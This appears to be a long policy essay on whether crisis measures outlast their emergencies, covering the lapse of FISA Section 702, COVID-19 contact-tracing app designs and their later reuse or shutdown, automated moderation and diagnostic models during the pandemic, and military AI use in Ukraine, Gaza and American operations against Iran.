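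The American lapses of 2020 and 2026 came from deadlock. Section 215, a power created after an earlier crisis, expired in 2020 partly because Congress was busy with coronavirus relief, according to GBH's *With Old GOP Consensus Changed, Senate Set To Resume Debate On FISA* (2020). In 2026 Congress gave itself ten more days to renew Section 702, and then another 45, The Washington Times (2026) reported. Democratic support then collapsed when President Trump chose Bill Pulte, a political loyalist, to lead the intelligence agencies temporarily, according to Sledge's *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (2026).

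Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026, but the agencies are still collecting. The surveillance court approved a year of collection in March, and the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026) explains that such approvals remain valid until their own expiry dates. Once they expire, agencies would generally need a separate court order for each target. Two senior senators have asked the administration to draft an executive order, if necessary, to fill the gap. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) reports that in mid-November Congress had still not settled whether to put a renewal into the annual defence bill.

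### Fear of blame or useful powers

*The NSA Surveillance Controversy* (Givens, 2013) lists several reasons why anti-terrorism laws are hard to remove. The laws may work, or a politician may fear being the one who "turned off the alarm system" shortly before an attack. Givens also notes that the legal scholars Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule doubt the ratchet effect altogether, because accounts of it often don't explain what causes it or why the result is bad.

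Counting attacks is not enough to establish whether a measure works. Suppose a country suffers one large attack every five years on average, and a new measure is meant to halve that rate. The probability of ten years without a large attack is e⁻¹, or 37%, if the measure works as intended, and e⁻², or 14%, if it does nothing. A decade without an attack is therefore only weak evidence for the measure, and a country that introduced five measures at once could not tell which of them had helped.

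Evidence of a measure's usefulness has only loosely predicted whether it lasted. The phone records programme ended only after a leak let outsiders examine it. European governments kept trying to restore data retention although the evidence for it was weak. France made emergency powers permanent after its parliament had found the state of emergency to be of limited use.

Section 702 has the strongest claim to be useful. *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* (McDaniel, 2026) reports that, according to the government, over 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on it. PCLOB's *Oversight Reports* lists a 2026 staff report that calls it one of the country's most valuable tools. The briefing figure measures how much agencies use the information, not what they would miss without it, and CyberScoop's *The surveillance law Congress can’t quit — and can’t explain* (2026)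 found that supporters and critics disagree about what the programme's numbers show. Despite these limits, Congress let Section 702 lapse even though the evidence for it is much better than the evidence for bulk phone records.

Fear of blame explains more, especially about how powers end. On 14 July 2016 Hollande announced that France's state of emergency would end within two weeks. That night a man drove a lorry into a crowd in Nice and killed 86 people, and parliament extended the emergency for six months. Politicians who saw that would be reluctant to announce an end to emergency powers themselves. Where powers did end, judges often made the decision, or the powers expired without a vote to abolish them, so no individual could be blamed. Public support after an attack makes it even safer for politicians to keep a power.

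TIA is the clearest exception, since Congress voted to close it two years after September 2001. But TIA was mostly research, so closing it did not remove a warning system that anyone relied on, and Congress had protected the related intelligence work. The lapse of Section 702 is a weak exception because members of Congress knew that collection would continue. They will face a harder choice on 17 March 2027, when, according to Sledge, the existing court orders run out. If Congress lets collection stop then, it will give up a programme that intelligence agencies consider essential, which would be unexpected if fear of blame drives its decisions.

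## COVID-19 tracing, health codes and automated moderation

Most governments that introduced COVID-19 tracing apps had closed them by the end of 2023, and few were forced to by a court or a deadlocked parliament. Before the apps closed, police in several countries used some of the data for other purposes. How much they could use depended largely on where engineers and health ministries had chosen, in the spring of 2020, to store the records of people's contacts.

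### How phones traced contacts

Contact tracers look for people who have been near an infected person and ask them to get tested or stay at home. Interviewing patients is slow, and a patient can't name the strangers on a bus. *Decentralized Privacy-Preserving Proximity Tracing* (Troncoso, Payer and colleagues, 2020) cites estimates that people passed on about half of all infections before they had symptoms, so a warning that took several days often came too late.

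Tracing apps used Bluetooth, the short-range radio in most smartphones. Each phone broadcast a random-looking code that changed every few minutes and stored the codes it received from phones nearby. The two main designs differed in where the codes were created and compared.

| Step | Central design | Decentralised design |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Creating codes | A server creates them and sends them to each phone | Each phone creates its own |
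| Meeting | Both phones store each other's codes | Both phones store each other's codes |
| Positive test | With permission, the patient's phone uploads the codes it received from others | With permission, the patient's phone uploads the keys to its own codes |
| Matching | The server works out whose codes they are | Every phone downloads the keys and checks its own records |
| Notification | The health authority contacts the people at risk | The phone shows an alert, and the authority doesn't learn who got one |

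In the decentralised design, the phone creates a new random key K every day. The code for time slot i is

cᵢ = f(K, i),

where f is a function that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. Anyone who has K can reproduce that day's codes, but nobody can work out K from the codes. The UK Health Security Agency's *NHS COVID-19 app* (2023), a privacy notice for the app used in England and Wales, explains that the code changed every 15 minutes. That makes 96 codes a day, so a patient could cover two weeks by uploading 14 keys instead of 1,344 codes.

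In the central design, the server has a permanent identifier for each user and a secret key S. It can create a code by encrypting the identifier:

c = E(S, identifier, time).

Only someone with S can turn the code back into the identifier.

Suppose Anna sits next to Ben on a train and tests positive two days later. In the centralised design, Anna's phone uploads Ben's codes, the server identifies Ben's account, and a tracer can call him. In the decentralised design, Anna's phone uploads only her own keys. Ben's phone downloads them, recreates Anna's codes and finds a match, and no one else has a record of the meeting. France chose a variant of the centralised design called ROBERT, in which Ben's phone would regularly query the server to check whether he was at risk, but the server still did the matching.

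Neither design could fix the weaknesses of Bluetooth. *The Fallibility of Contact-Tracing Apps* (Sapiezynski, Pruessing and Sekara, 2020) describes an earlier test with identical phones in an empty room, in which it was very hard to tell one metre from three. Signals also pass through walls, so a neighbour in the next flat can look like a close contact, while a phone in a back pocket can make someone standing face to face seem far away. Sapiezynski and colleagues also estimated that under 45% of the world's population had a smartphone and that about three-quarters of those phones supported the necessary type of Bluetooth, which implies that about a third of humanity could have used such an app.

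### How the design limited later use

Police who seized the server of a decentralised tracing system would find keys from infected users, without names or lists of contacts. To learn who had met whom, they would need the phones, which deleted old codes after about two weeks.

A central server holds much more, because every infected user uploads a list of contacts, most of whom are healthy and have uploaded nothing. If two patients' lists overlap, the operator can join them and gradually build a map of who meets whom. Troncoso and colleagues warned in May 2020 that law enforcement with access to the server's keys could also identify people from codes observed in the past and follow their later movements. They had designed the rival system, so they had an interest in the comparison, but there was soon an example of police access in Singapore.

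The decentralised design also had drawbacks. A technically skilled user could log when each code arrived and work out which acquaintance had tested positive, which was harder to do with a central system. Health authorities also had less information, so they could not call anyone who ignored an alert. In Singapore, by contrast, tracers could call the people on the list, and MDDI's *Amendments In Covid-19 (Temporary Measures) Act* (2021), a statement on the digital ministry's website, credits the app and related tools with cutting the average tracing time from four days to less than one and a half.

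Apple and Google constrained this choice for many governments. Apple restricted how apps could use Bluetooth in the background, and Sapiezynski and colleagues report that Britain, Norway, Australia and Singapore quickly found that their more intrusive apps did not work on iPhones. Apple and Google offered a system that did work, but only for decentralised apps. Germany dropped its plans for a central app in April 2020, and Britain did so in June. In their review *Under Surveillance*, the civil-liberties organisations ECNL, INCLO and Privacy International object that two companies could dictate the protocol and so shape public health policy. The objection is fair, although the companies' rule also gave many people more privacy than their own governments had planned.

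### What happened to the systems

| System | Purpose | Other use | End of tracing | Fate of the data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TraceTogether, Singapore | Find contacts | Murder investigation | Scaled down by February 2023, ended January 2024 | Deleted, except data on the murder case |
| Corona-Warn-App, Germany | Warn contacts | None known | 30 April 2023 | Short-lived codes; certificates and diaries stayed on phones |
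| Luca, Germany | Record visits to venues | Search for witnesses in Mainz | Spring 2022 | Check-ins expired after about a month |
| NHS COVID-19 app, England and Wales | Warn contacts | None known | 27 April 2023 | Anonymous data kept for a set period |
| Google-Apple system | Run decentralised apps | None known | Google's part ended by 18 September 2023 | Stored on phones; iPhones deleted it at shutdown |
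| Security service's phone tracking, Israel | Find contacts | Counterterrorism, before and after | December 2021 | The service kept its main database |
| Tracing platform, South Korea | Reconstruct patients' movements | Publication of patients' routes | Routine use ended in early 2022 | Venue check-ins expired after four weeks; the legal power remains |
| Health codes, China | Control movement | Stopping bank protesters | From December 2022 | Varied by city |

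#### Singapore

Singapore's government launched TraceTogether in March 2020 and published its source code. Fortune (2021) reports that the authorities disclosed in January 2021 that police had used the data in a murder investigation, months after the minister in charge had promised strict limits. The criminal procedure code already let police demand data for an investigation, so they needed no new power.

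Parliament responded in February 2021 by limiting police access to seven categories of serious offence, including terrorism, kidnapping and rape. Officials who misused the data faced up to two years in prison. Thai PBS World reported that the minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, took responsibility for not having made police access clear from the start. The law narrowed that access but confirmed that police could use a health system for criminal investigations.

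It had no fixed end date and left a minister to decide when the pandemic no longer required tracing, so the system could have continued indefinitely. Mothership (2023) reported in February 2023 that the health ministry had deleted the identifiable contact data from its servers. The government kept registration details for another year so that it could restart the system quickly if a dangerous variant appeared. MDDI's *Discontinuation of TraceTogether and SafeEntry* (2024) then announced that the government had deleted those details as well and dismantled the servers. Police will keep the data from the murder case indefinitely, in case someone later challenges the conviction or sentence.

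Outsiders cannot independently verify that Singapore's government deleted the contact tracing data. Techgoondu's *Contact tracing data deleted in Singapore but audit will add transparency* (2024) calls for an audit and notes that about 10 million tourists also had to use the systems. A decentralised app would need a much smaller audit, because the central server never receives the contact records.

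#### Germany's two apps

Germany had centralised and decentralised tracing systems at the same time, under the same data-protection law. The Corona-Warn-App was decentralised. Luca, a private app, recorded people's names and contact details when they checked in at restaurants and events. Over 13 of the 16 federal states introduced it, according to The National's *Germany's Covid tracing app data used illegally by police* (2022). Luca encrypted these records, and no one could read them unless both the venue and the local health department agreed.

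In November 2021 a man died after a fall outside a restaurant in Mainz, and police looked for witnesses. German law allowed data from the Luca app to be used only for tracing infections. The National says the health department reportedly simulated an infection at the restaurant, which unlocked the guests' details. Police then contacted 21 people. According to DW's *German police under fire for misuse of COVID app* (2022), prosecutors promised not to use the data further, and Luca's developer said it often received such requests for data and routinely refused them.

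The legal ban and the double lock both failed because they relied on officials and a restaurant to refuse a police request. The Corona-Warn-App did not need anyone to refuse, because no office had a guest list to hand over. German police had already consulted restaurants' paper guest lists in the summer of 2020, so this kind of reuse did not require digital technology.

The federal states let their Luca contracts end in 2022, and the company turned the app into a payment service for restaurants. This was also function creep, but customers could decline to use it.

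The Corona-Warn-App's design made its benefits hard to measure. The German Federal Government reports 48 million downloads and nine million shared positive test results. The opposition's parliamentary question in the Bundestag's *Bilanz der Corona-Warn-App des Bundes* describes the same nine million as warnings triggered. But one shared result could alert 20 phones or none, and the central server could not count the alerts. DocCheck's *Corona App Schatz oder Schrott* puts the total cost at €220 million, or about €4.60 per download. The government closed the app despite the money already spent.

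#### England and Wales, and the Google-Apple system

The server behind the NHS COVID-19 app received anonymous measurements of how long contacts lasted and how close they were, but it did not record matches. The UK Health Security Agency used the measurements to check whether the risk calculation worked. The app's venue check-in closed in February 2022, before the app itself. *NHS COVID-19 app statistics* (2023) records that users learned of the final closure a month in advance and that the app was removed from the app stores in May 2023.

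The app closed even though a study cited by The Colorado Sun credited it with preventing up to a million infections. Australia closed its central app, COVIDSafe, in August 2022, and an Australian study found that it had made no meaningful contribution. Both apps had one purpose, and both closed when governments stopped asking contacts to stay at home.

Britain's separate NHS App, by contrast, stayed in use after people stopped needing vaccine passes, because they also used it to order prescriptions and book appointments. It began to show proof of vaccination in 2021, and grew from about 4 million users in May of that year to more than 30 million by early 2023. Part of this surge was people joining earlier than they would have without the pandemic.

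Google and Apple controlled the closure of many other systems. In their *Exposure Notifications Frequently Asked Questions* (2020), the companies promised to disable their system region by region when it was no longer needed. 9to5Mac reported that a later iPhone update let health authorities turn it off and automatically deleted the stored contacts. In Colorado, users had sent alerts to nearly 2 million people before the shutdown. Even the operators knew little about how many infections the alerts prevented. A study from Pennsylvania estimated between 7 and 69 for every 1,000 alerts, which would mean 14,000 to 138,000 in Colorado.

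Google's *Exposure Notifications API service update* (2023) states that the system has been unavailable since 18 September 2023. A government that wanted to revive its Android app would therefore need Google's cooperation or a different technology. The European Commission's *COVID-19 contact tracing and warning apps* reports that up to 19 countries exchanged warnings through a shared gateway, which the EU retired after February 2023 but can reactivate. The gateway only passes keys between national apps, so it would be of little use unless those apps were revived too.

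#### Israel

In March 2020 Israel's government authorised the Shin Bet, the domestic security service, to trace patients' contacts from phone data. People could not opt out. The service had little to build because it had secretly been collecting call and location records on nearly everyone in the country for almost two decades.

The Supreme Court ruled in April 2020 that the programme needed a law, and parliament passed one in July. In March 2021 the court limited the tracking to patients who refused to cooperate with human tracers. The government revived broader tracking for less than a week when the Omicron variant arrived that November. Israel's state comptroller had found in 2020 that about 3.5% of the people the Shin Bet identified were infected, compared with 24% of those found by human tracers. The groups may have differed, since tracers could concentrate on households and close friends,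 but the system still sent many uninfected people into quarantine.

The database remained with the Shin Bet. In May 2021 the service sent threatening text messages to Palestinians whose phones were tracked near clashes at the Al-Aqsa Mosque in Jerusalem, including some who had taken no part. It could have done this without the pandemic, which mainly made a secret capability public, so the messages are poor evidence that COVID-19 expanded its technical abilities.

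#### South Korea

After an outbreak of the respiratory disease MERS in 2015, South Korea's parliament allowed health authorities to demand phone location and card payment data without a warrant. In March 2020 the government connected these sources in an online platform for tracing COVID-19 patients. The government said the platform cut the time needed to reconstruct a patient's movements from about a day to ten minutes.

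Officials also published patients' routes, sometimes in enough detail for neighbours to identify the patients. In May 2020, after an outbreak in nightclubs in Seoul's Itaewon district, officials collected the details of about 10,000 people whose phones had been near the clubs. Some of the clubs served gay customers, who could lose jobs or family ties if they were outed. In 2024, the Constitutional Court upheld the legal provision that allowed the collection.

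South Korea stopped detailed tracing in early 2022, when Omicron produced more cases than officials could investigate. The country had adopted the legal power to trace in response to the 2015 MERS outbreak and kept it afterward, and the rest of the world learned of it during COVID-19. The power is still in force, so South Korea could resume tracing in the next epidemic.

#### China

China used health codes to restrict movement as well as trace contacts. From February 2020, software in the payment app Alipay and the messaging app WeChat gave people a green, yellow or red code based on their travel, health reports and possible exposure. Guards checked the codes at stations, shops and housing estates. People with a red code could not travel and might have to quarantine. Local governments set many of the rules.

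In June 2022, customers of several rural banks in Henan province who could not withdraw their savings planned to protest in the provincial capital, Zhengzhou. Many found that their health codes had turned red although they had no known exposure to the virus. The city investigated and counted 1,317 affected depositors, of whom 446 had scanned a code on reaching Zhengzhou and 871 had scanned one elsewhere without entering the city. It punished five officials who, according to the official account, had decided to turn the codes red without authority. Hundreds of depositors still protested in Zhengzhou on 10 July, and men in plain clothes violently broke up the demonstration.

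The punishments show that the central government did not want local officials to use the codes so openly for other purposes. Such use was easy because officials did not need to persuade a court or a technology company, and the depositors had no quick way to contest the colour of a code.

China stopped requiring health codes in most places when it abandoned its strict COVID-19 policy in December 2022, and daily checks at doors largely ended. Phone companies deleted the data behind a separate national travel code, and the city of Wuxi announced in March 2023 that it had destroyed more than a billion items of pandemic data. But the technical system behind the health codes survived in places where the city had found another use for it. Shanghai, for example, kept its code as a general pass for public transport, hospitals and libraries.

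### Lasting surveillance or old practices

In March 2020 the historian Yuval Noah Harari warned in the Financial Times that emergency measures tend to outlast emergencies. His example was Israel, which declared a state of emergency during its 1948 war and kept some of the resulting decrees for decades. Burman, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, summarises Harari as fearing both that pandemic surveillance would become permanent and that governments would use it to regulate other parts of life.

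Tréguer (2021), in *The Virus of Surveillance*, made a similar case, citing measures such as a Polish app that required people in quarantine to send selfies from home to the police. Tréguer also argued that liberal and authoritarian governments differed more in the degree of their surveillance than in its nature. In March 2020, France's interior minister said that digital tracking was "not in the French culture", but France released a centralised tracing app that June.

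Burman expected less change, since most governments were relying on powers they already had. Taiwan, for example, combined its health-insurance and immigration databases to find recent travellers. Burman names Britain's Coronavirus Act as an exception, but most of that act's temporary provisions expired in March 2022. He did not rule out a lasting expansion if the pandemic went on longer than expected.

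Evidence since 2023 supports Burman on Germany, England and Wales, and the other European countries that used the decentralised system. They closed their apps, and police had no central store of contacts to use. In Singapore, fears that the data would be reused proved correct, but fears of permanence did not. The government let police use the data, then restricted access, and finally deleted nearly all of it.

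Burman's account also fits Israel and South Korea, since both relied on powers that predated COVID-19. Those powers are still available, so this should do little to reassure anyone worried about surveillance there. In China, Harari's warning about reuse came true within about two years. The warning about permanence was mostly wrong about the health codes themselves, though China's wider surveillance system never depended on them.

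Tréguer has a stronger case on health data than on tracing apps. One trend the article identifies is closer cooperation between governments and private companies. In March 2020 the American data company Palantir began working on a COVID-19 data store for England's health service for a nominal £1. A £23 million contract followed that December, and in 2023 a group led by Palantir won a contract worth up to £330 million to connect the health service's data. The service had needed to connect its records for years. Without the pandemic it might have hired another company, but the emergency gave Palantir experience and contacts that its competitors lacked.

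ECNL, INCLO and Privacy International similarly report that Colombia, India and South Africa announced plans to use pandemic data for national health platforms, though the announcements don't show that the platforms went into regular use. India went further with its tracing app, Aarogya Setu. Burman wrote in 2020 that the app had started as voluntary but had become practically mandatory. The government later said that it had disabled the tracing and deleted the contact data, but it turned the app into a general health service. Among tracing apps, Aarogya Setu is one of the clearest cases of a system outliving its original purpose, with a large user base gained because of the pandemic.

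### Moderation without moderators

Unlike the operators of tracing apps, social media companies had to rely on machine learning almost overnight. In mid-March 2020 YouTube and Facebook sent most of their human moderators home. Many could not moderate from home because they handled private data or disturbing images, so both companies let software remove more posts without a person checking them first.

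Their published enforcement figures show opposite effects for different kinds of content.

| Items removed or otherwise acted on, in millions | January–March 2020 | April–June 2020 | July–September 2020 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| YouTube videos | 6.1 | 11.4 | 7.9 |
| Facebook hate speech | 9.6 | 22.5 | 22.1 |
| Facebook suicide and self-injury | 1.7 | 0.9 | 1.3 |

YouTube said it had to choose between removing too little and too much, and chose to remove too much. Appeals rose from about 166,000 in the first quarter to 325,000 in the second. YouTube reinstated about 41,000 videos in the first quarter, about 25% of those appealed, and about 161,000 in the second, nearly half.

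For every 1,000 videos removed, YouTube reinstated about 7 before the change and 14 during it. Users appealed about 3% of removals in both quarters, so the increase does not simply reflect more people complaining. The number of mistakes was probably higher than these figures suggest, because most people whose videos are removed never appeal. YouTube partly allowed for mistakes by usually not issuing a strike, which can lead to the loss of an account, when no person had reviewed the video.

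Comparing only with the previous quarter exaggerates the jump in removals. YouTube had removed 9.0 million videos in the second quarter of 2019, so the 2020 figure was about 25% higher than a year earlier. Software was already the first to flag most of the removed videos, about 93% in the first quarter of 2020 and 95% in the second. The pandemic changed who made the final decision much more than who found the video.

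In September 2020 YouTube's chief product officer, Neal Mohan, told the Financial Times that the company was bringing back more human review because people made more precise decisions. Removals fell by almost a third in the third quarter. YouTube thus largely reversed its move to removal without review, while automatic detection continued its existing trend.

Facebook's software could not replace people for posts about suicide, where a cry for help can look like encouragement to self-harm. The number of these posts Facebook acted on fell by almost half and recovered only partly when more reviewers returned. Facebook also had too few staff to review most appeals. Users could record that they disagreed with a decision, but Facebook often didn't review the post again, so its reinstatement figures for those months can't show whether the software made more mistakes. In November 2020, more than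 200 moderators, some of whom had to return to the office, wrote in an open letter that the company's attempt to rely on AI had failed.

Action on hate speech, however, stayed high after the reviewers returned. Facebook attributed much of the increase to better detection in English and new detection in languages such as Spanish and Arabic. It had been developing this technology before the pandemic, so the continued high level is weak evidence of a ratchet effect. Action on hate speech later declined for political reasons. In January 2025 Facebook's parent company, Meta, loosened its hate speech rules and limited automatic enforcement mainly to serious violations. Facebook acted on 3.4 million items in the first quarter of that year, about a third of the figure for early 2020.

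### Diagnostic models that hospitals could not use

Researchers also rushed to train models to detect COVID-19 or predict which patients would become seriously ill. Laboratory tests were scarce in early 2020, and a chest X-ray or CT scan takes only minutes, so software that could recognise the disease in an image would have been useful.

Laure Wynants and colleagues reviewed this work in the medical journal BMJ and updated the review as new studies appeared. The version published in early 2021 covered 232 models, including 118 for diagnosis. They rated 226 at high risk of bias and the other six at unclear risk. Only two of the 232 seemed promising enough to test further.

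Michael Roberts and colleagues examined models based on chest images in *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate for COVID-19* (2021). They screened 2,212 papers and preprints from January to early October 2020 for relevance and quality, then reviewed 62 in detail. They judged that none of the models was fit for clinical use.

Because of one common mistake, a model could score well and still be useless. Several teams took their COVID-19 images from adults and their comparison images from a collection of X-rays of children aged one to five. A model could separate the two groups almost perfectly by recognising children's smaller chests, without learning anything about the disease. Other teams combined public collections that contained copies of the same images, so they unknowingly tested a model on images already used to train it.

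In 2021, Alex DeGrave, Joseph Janizek and Su-In Lee reported that their models for detecting COVID-19 performed well on images from the same sources as the training data but much worse on images from other hospitals. The models had partly relied on features such as text markers and the patient's position, which differed because the images of infected and healthy patients came from different sources. More data of the same kind would not have solved this, because the same shortcut would have worked in the new data.

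These results concern models from 2020 and are weak evidence of what medical AI can do now, but they show what can happen when a crisis removes the usual time for testing. In the cost model's terms, the trial revealed only a small benefit where users had expected a large one.

Dozens of hospitals in the United States used a tool from before the pandemic, the Deterioration Index, on COVID-19 patients. The index is part of Epic's patient-record system and estimates how likely a patient is to get worse. Doctors at the University of Michigan tested it on 392 COVID-19 patients and found that it ranked a patient who later deteriorated above one who did not about 79% of the time. That is moderately good, but most patients fell in a middle range where the score gave doctors little guidance. Hospitals could go on using the index for other illnesses, whereas a model that could only look for COVID-19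 on an X-ray lost most of its purpose once a nasal swab gave an answer in 15 minutes.

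## Wars and the military use of AI

Most of the technology that governments built for COVID-19 was specific to the disease and lost its purpose when the disease became manageable. Governments at war also fund research that has many uses outside war, and the Second World War ended long enough ago for economists to measure what became of that research.

### American research contracts in the Second World War

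In 1941 the United States set up the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), which paid universities and companies to work on radar, penicillin and dozens of other projects. The government closed it in 1947. Gross and Sampat (2023), in *America, Jump-Started*, gathered data on every invention OSRD had funded. They compared places and fields where it had funded much of the wartime invention with those where it had funded little or none.

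The funded places pulled ahead after the war, with more patents, more new high-tech companies and growing employment in those industries. The lead lasted until at least the 1970s, more than 20 years after OSRD closed. American invention as a whole also moved permanently towards the technologies that OSRD had funded. This change in direction doesn't establish that the country invented more in total than it would have without the war.

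OSRD wanted results quickly and gave much of its money to places that were already strong in research, some of which would have grown anyway. Military research money also returned within a few years because of the Cold War, which makes the lasting effect of the wartime money harder to isolate. Gross and Sampat attribute the persistence mainly to agglomeration, meaning that engineers and companies do better near others in the same field, and to self-reinforcing growth. This is close to Arthur's theory of increasing returns, applied to regions instead of technologies.

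The ability to invent outlasted the agency and its contracts, because the trained people and the companies that employed them remained.

In a second paper, *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model*, Gross and Sampat argue that OSRD's methods are still relevant in a crisis but caution against generalising from that war. One reason for caution is that Washington had funded very little university research before 1940, so OSRD greatly increased the total. Private investors were already putting huge sums into AI before the wars of the 2020s, so military spending adds proportionally less.

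### Ukraine

Within three weeks of Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, Ukraine's defence ministry was using facial recognition from Clearview AI, an American company that matches faces against billions of photographs collected from the internet, many of them from the Russian social network VKontakte. Clearview offered the service for free, and Ukrainian officials used it to identify dead soldiers and check people at roadblocks. *Time* magazine reported that by November 2023 more than 1,500 officials in 18 government agencies had used it to identify over 230,000 Russian soldiers and officials, though some of those matches may have been wrong.

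Clearview had built its product for American police before Ukraine adopted it during the war. Ukraine paid nothing for the tool and had little to install, so sunk costs would give it hardly any reason to keep the tool after the war.

#### Drones that lose their signal

Small attack drones usually depend on a pilot who watches their video and steers by radio. In Ukraine, both armies jam those signals, and the link is weakest just before impact, when the drone flies low and hills or buildings block the radio. Ukrainian manufacturers responded with terminal guidance. The pilot marks a target on the screen, and software on the drone keeps it centred in the image while the drone flies the last few hundred metres without a signal.

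CSIS reported in March 2025 that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones that hit their target from 10–20% to about 70–80%. If that is right, an army needs about a fifth as many drones for each hit. Even so, few of Ukraine's drones used AI in 2024. It bought about 10,000 drones with AI, equal to about 0.5% of the almost two million drones of all kinds it produced that year.

Jamming also encouraged a solution that doesn't need AI. From 2024 Russia, and then Ukraine, flew growing numbers of drones that trail a thin fibre-optic cable, which a jammer can't affect. The cable limits the drone's range and can snag, but the pilot keeps full control. An adversary who adapts therefore creates demand for whatever works against the latest countermeasure, which isn't necessarily AI.

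#### Battlefield data

Years of drone flights have given Ukraine a very large store of combat video. *Ukraine to give Britain access to battlefield data to train AI* (Antoniuk, 2026) describes Avengers Labs, a defence ministry platform that holds millions of images of tanks, artillery, infantry and aircraft. The ministry says systems trained on this material analyse more than 100,000 drone video feeds a month and help identify about 70% of enemy targets in real time. UNITED24 Media's *What Can Ukraine's Battlefield AI Do?* reports that detecting Russian equipment takes 2.2 seconds. The 70% and 2.2-second figures both come from the Ukrainian side, which is looking for foreign partners, and neither includes the rate of false alarms.

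Access to combat data for training AI widened quickly in 2026. In January, Ukraine opened a secure "Dataroom" with the American company Palantir, where Ukrainian defence companies can train and test their algorithms, as Gosselin-Malo (2026) reports in *Ukraine feeds sensitive military data to Palantir AI for training*. By June, over 100 companies had access, according to УНН's *Понад 100 українських компаній отримали доступ до бойових даних для навчання ШІ*, and one of their main aims was to detect and destroy Shahed attack drones.

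These platforms are too new to be much evidence of what Ukraine will do in peacetime. But they accumulate data that stays useful, which the earlier cases mostly did not. A labelled image of a tank is useful for as long as armies use that tank, whereas contact-tracing records were useless after two weeks.

### Gaza

Israel's military had begun using AI to recommend targets before the Hamas attack of October 2023. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* names two of the systems, Gospel and Lavender, which combine intelligence and recommend targets. Gospel mainly proposes buildings and other sites. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, told the Israeli news site Ynet in 2023 that the military used to produce 50 targets a year in Gaza and that the new system had produced 100 in one day during the fighting of May 2021. The military has openly described Gospel as a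 way to produce targets faster.

Lavender is more disputed because it concerns people. In April 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian magazine *+972* and the Hebrew news site Local Call published interviews with six unnamed intelligence officers. They said the system had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants early in the war. Some said they had spent about 20 seconds on each name before approving a strike, mostly to check that the target was a man, although they knew the system was wrong in about 10% of cases.

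The Israeli military denied using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said that analysts must independently check that each target is lawful. The military and the six officers agree that the database exists and that analysts consulted it, but they disagree about how much checking followed. Outsiders can't settle that without records that Israel keeps secret. The officers' similar descriptions are significant evidence, but they can't establish how common those practices were across the military.

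The war also increased Israel's use of commercial AI. In February 2025 the Associated Press reported that the military's use of AI from Microsoft and OpenAI in March 2024 was nearly 200 times as high as in the week before the October attack. Such a large increase suggests that use before the attack was very low. The military used much of the AI to transcribe and translate intercepted speech. In September 2025 Microsoft cut off some services to an Israeli intelligence unit after *The Guardian* reported that the unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. The newspaper's sources said the unit planned to move the data to Amazon.

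### Commercial language models in American operations

The US military's use of language models was already growing before the fighting of 2026. OpenAI dropped its general ban on military use in January 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, and that December it opened a chatbot portal, GenAI.mil, to its staff. Any claim about how the fighting affected adoption has to account for this earlier growth.

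In January 2026 American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Defense One (2026) recounts reports that planners had used Anthropic's model Claude, and similar reports followed the US and Israeli attack on Iran on 28 February. Defense One adds that Claude was one part of a larger system, Maven, which the Pentagon began developing in 2017 and which Palantir now supplies. Maven combines intelligence from many sources to identify and rank targets. The Washington Institute describes Claude as an additional "reasoning layer" within it.

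American forces reportedly struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 13,000 in 38 days, an average of about 320 a day after the first day. In a briefing reported by DefenseScoop, Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the operation, said AI did in seconds work that had taken hours or days. He also said humans would always make the final decision on what to shoot.

AI's speed had some clear benefits. The Washington Institute cites the head of Air Force special operations as saying that AI had cut the time it took to warn pilots of threats from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds. For an aircraft near an air-defence missile, that could decide whether the crew survives.

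Whether the speed helped win the war is much more doubtful. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that by July Cooper had told Washington that the target list was mostly exhausted. In late November Iran was still striking American forces in the region. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with military victory. Maven could help find targets faster, but it had no bearing on whether destroying 13,000 of them would make Iran give in.

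On the first day of the war, a missile hit a girls' school in the Iranian city of Minab. O'Connor puts the toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children, while Defense One put it at 175 in March. Media reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon has not published its investigation, so software's role remains uncertain. An old entry in a target database could have led to the same strike without any language model. A Ukrainian drone developer quoted in Livingstone's *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026) nevertheless saw a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare in the strike.

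The strike did not slow adoption. On 31 August the Pentagon added ChatGPT and xAI's Grok to its portal, which already offered Google's Gemini (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). But access does not guarantee heavy use. One official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home achieved as much as four hours on government systems, which did not allow staff to build agents (2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

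### When a supplier sets limits

Anthropic's contracts banned using Claude for autonomous lethal warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) bases its timeline of the dispute on a later court opinion.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
| --- | --- |
| January | Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth orders "any lawful use" terms in AI contracts |
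| 24 February | Hegseth gives Anthropic three days to accept |
| 26 February | Anthropic refuses |
| 28 February | The war with Iran begins |
| 3 March | Hegseth formally declares Claude a supply chain risk |
| 6 March | The Pentagon orders staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days |

The Pentagon was ordering Claude's removal while its forces were reportedly using Claude in a war. The dispute began before the fighting, so the war didn't cause it.

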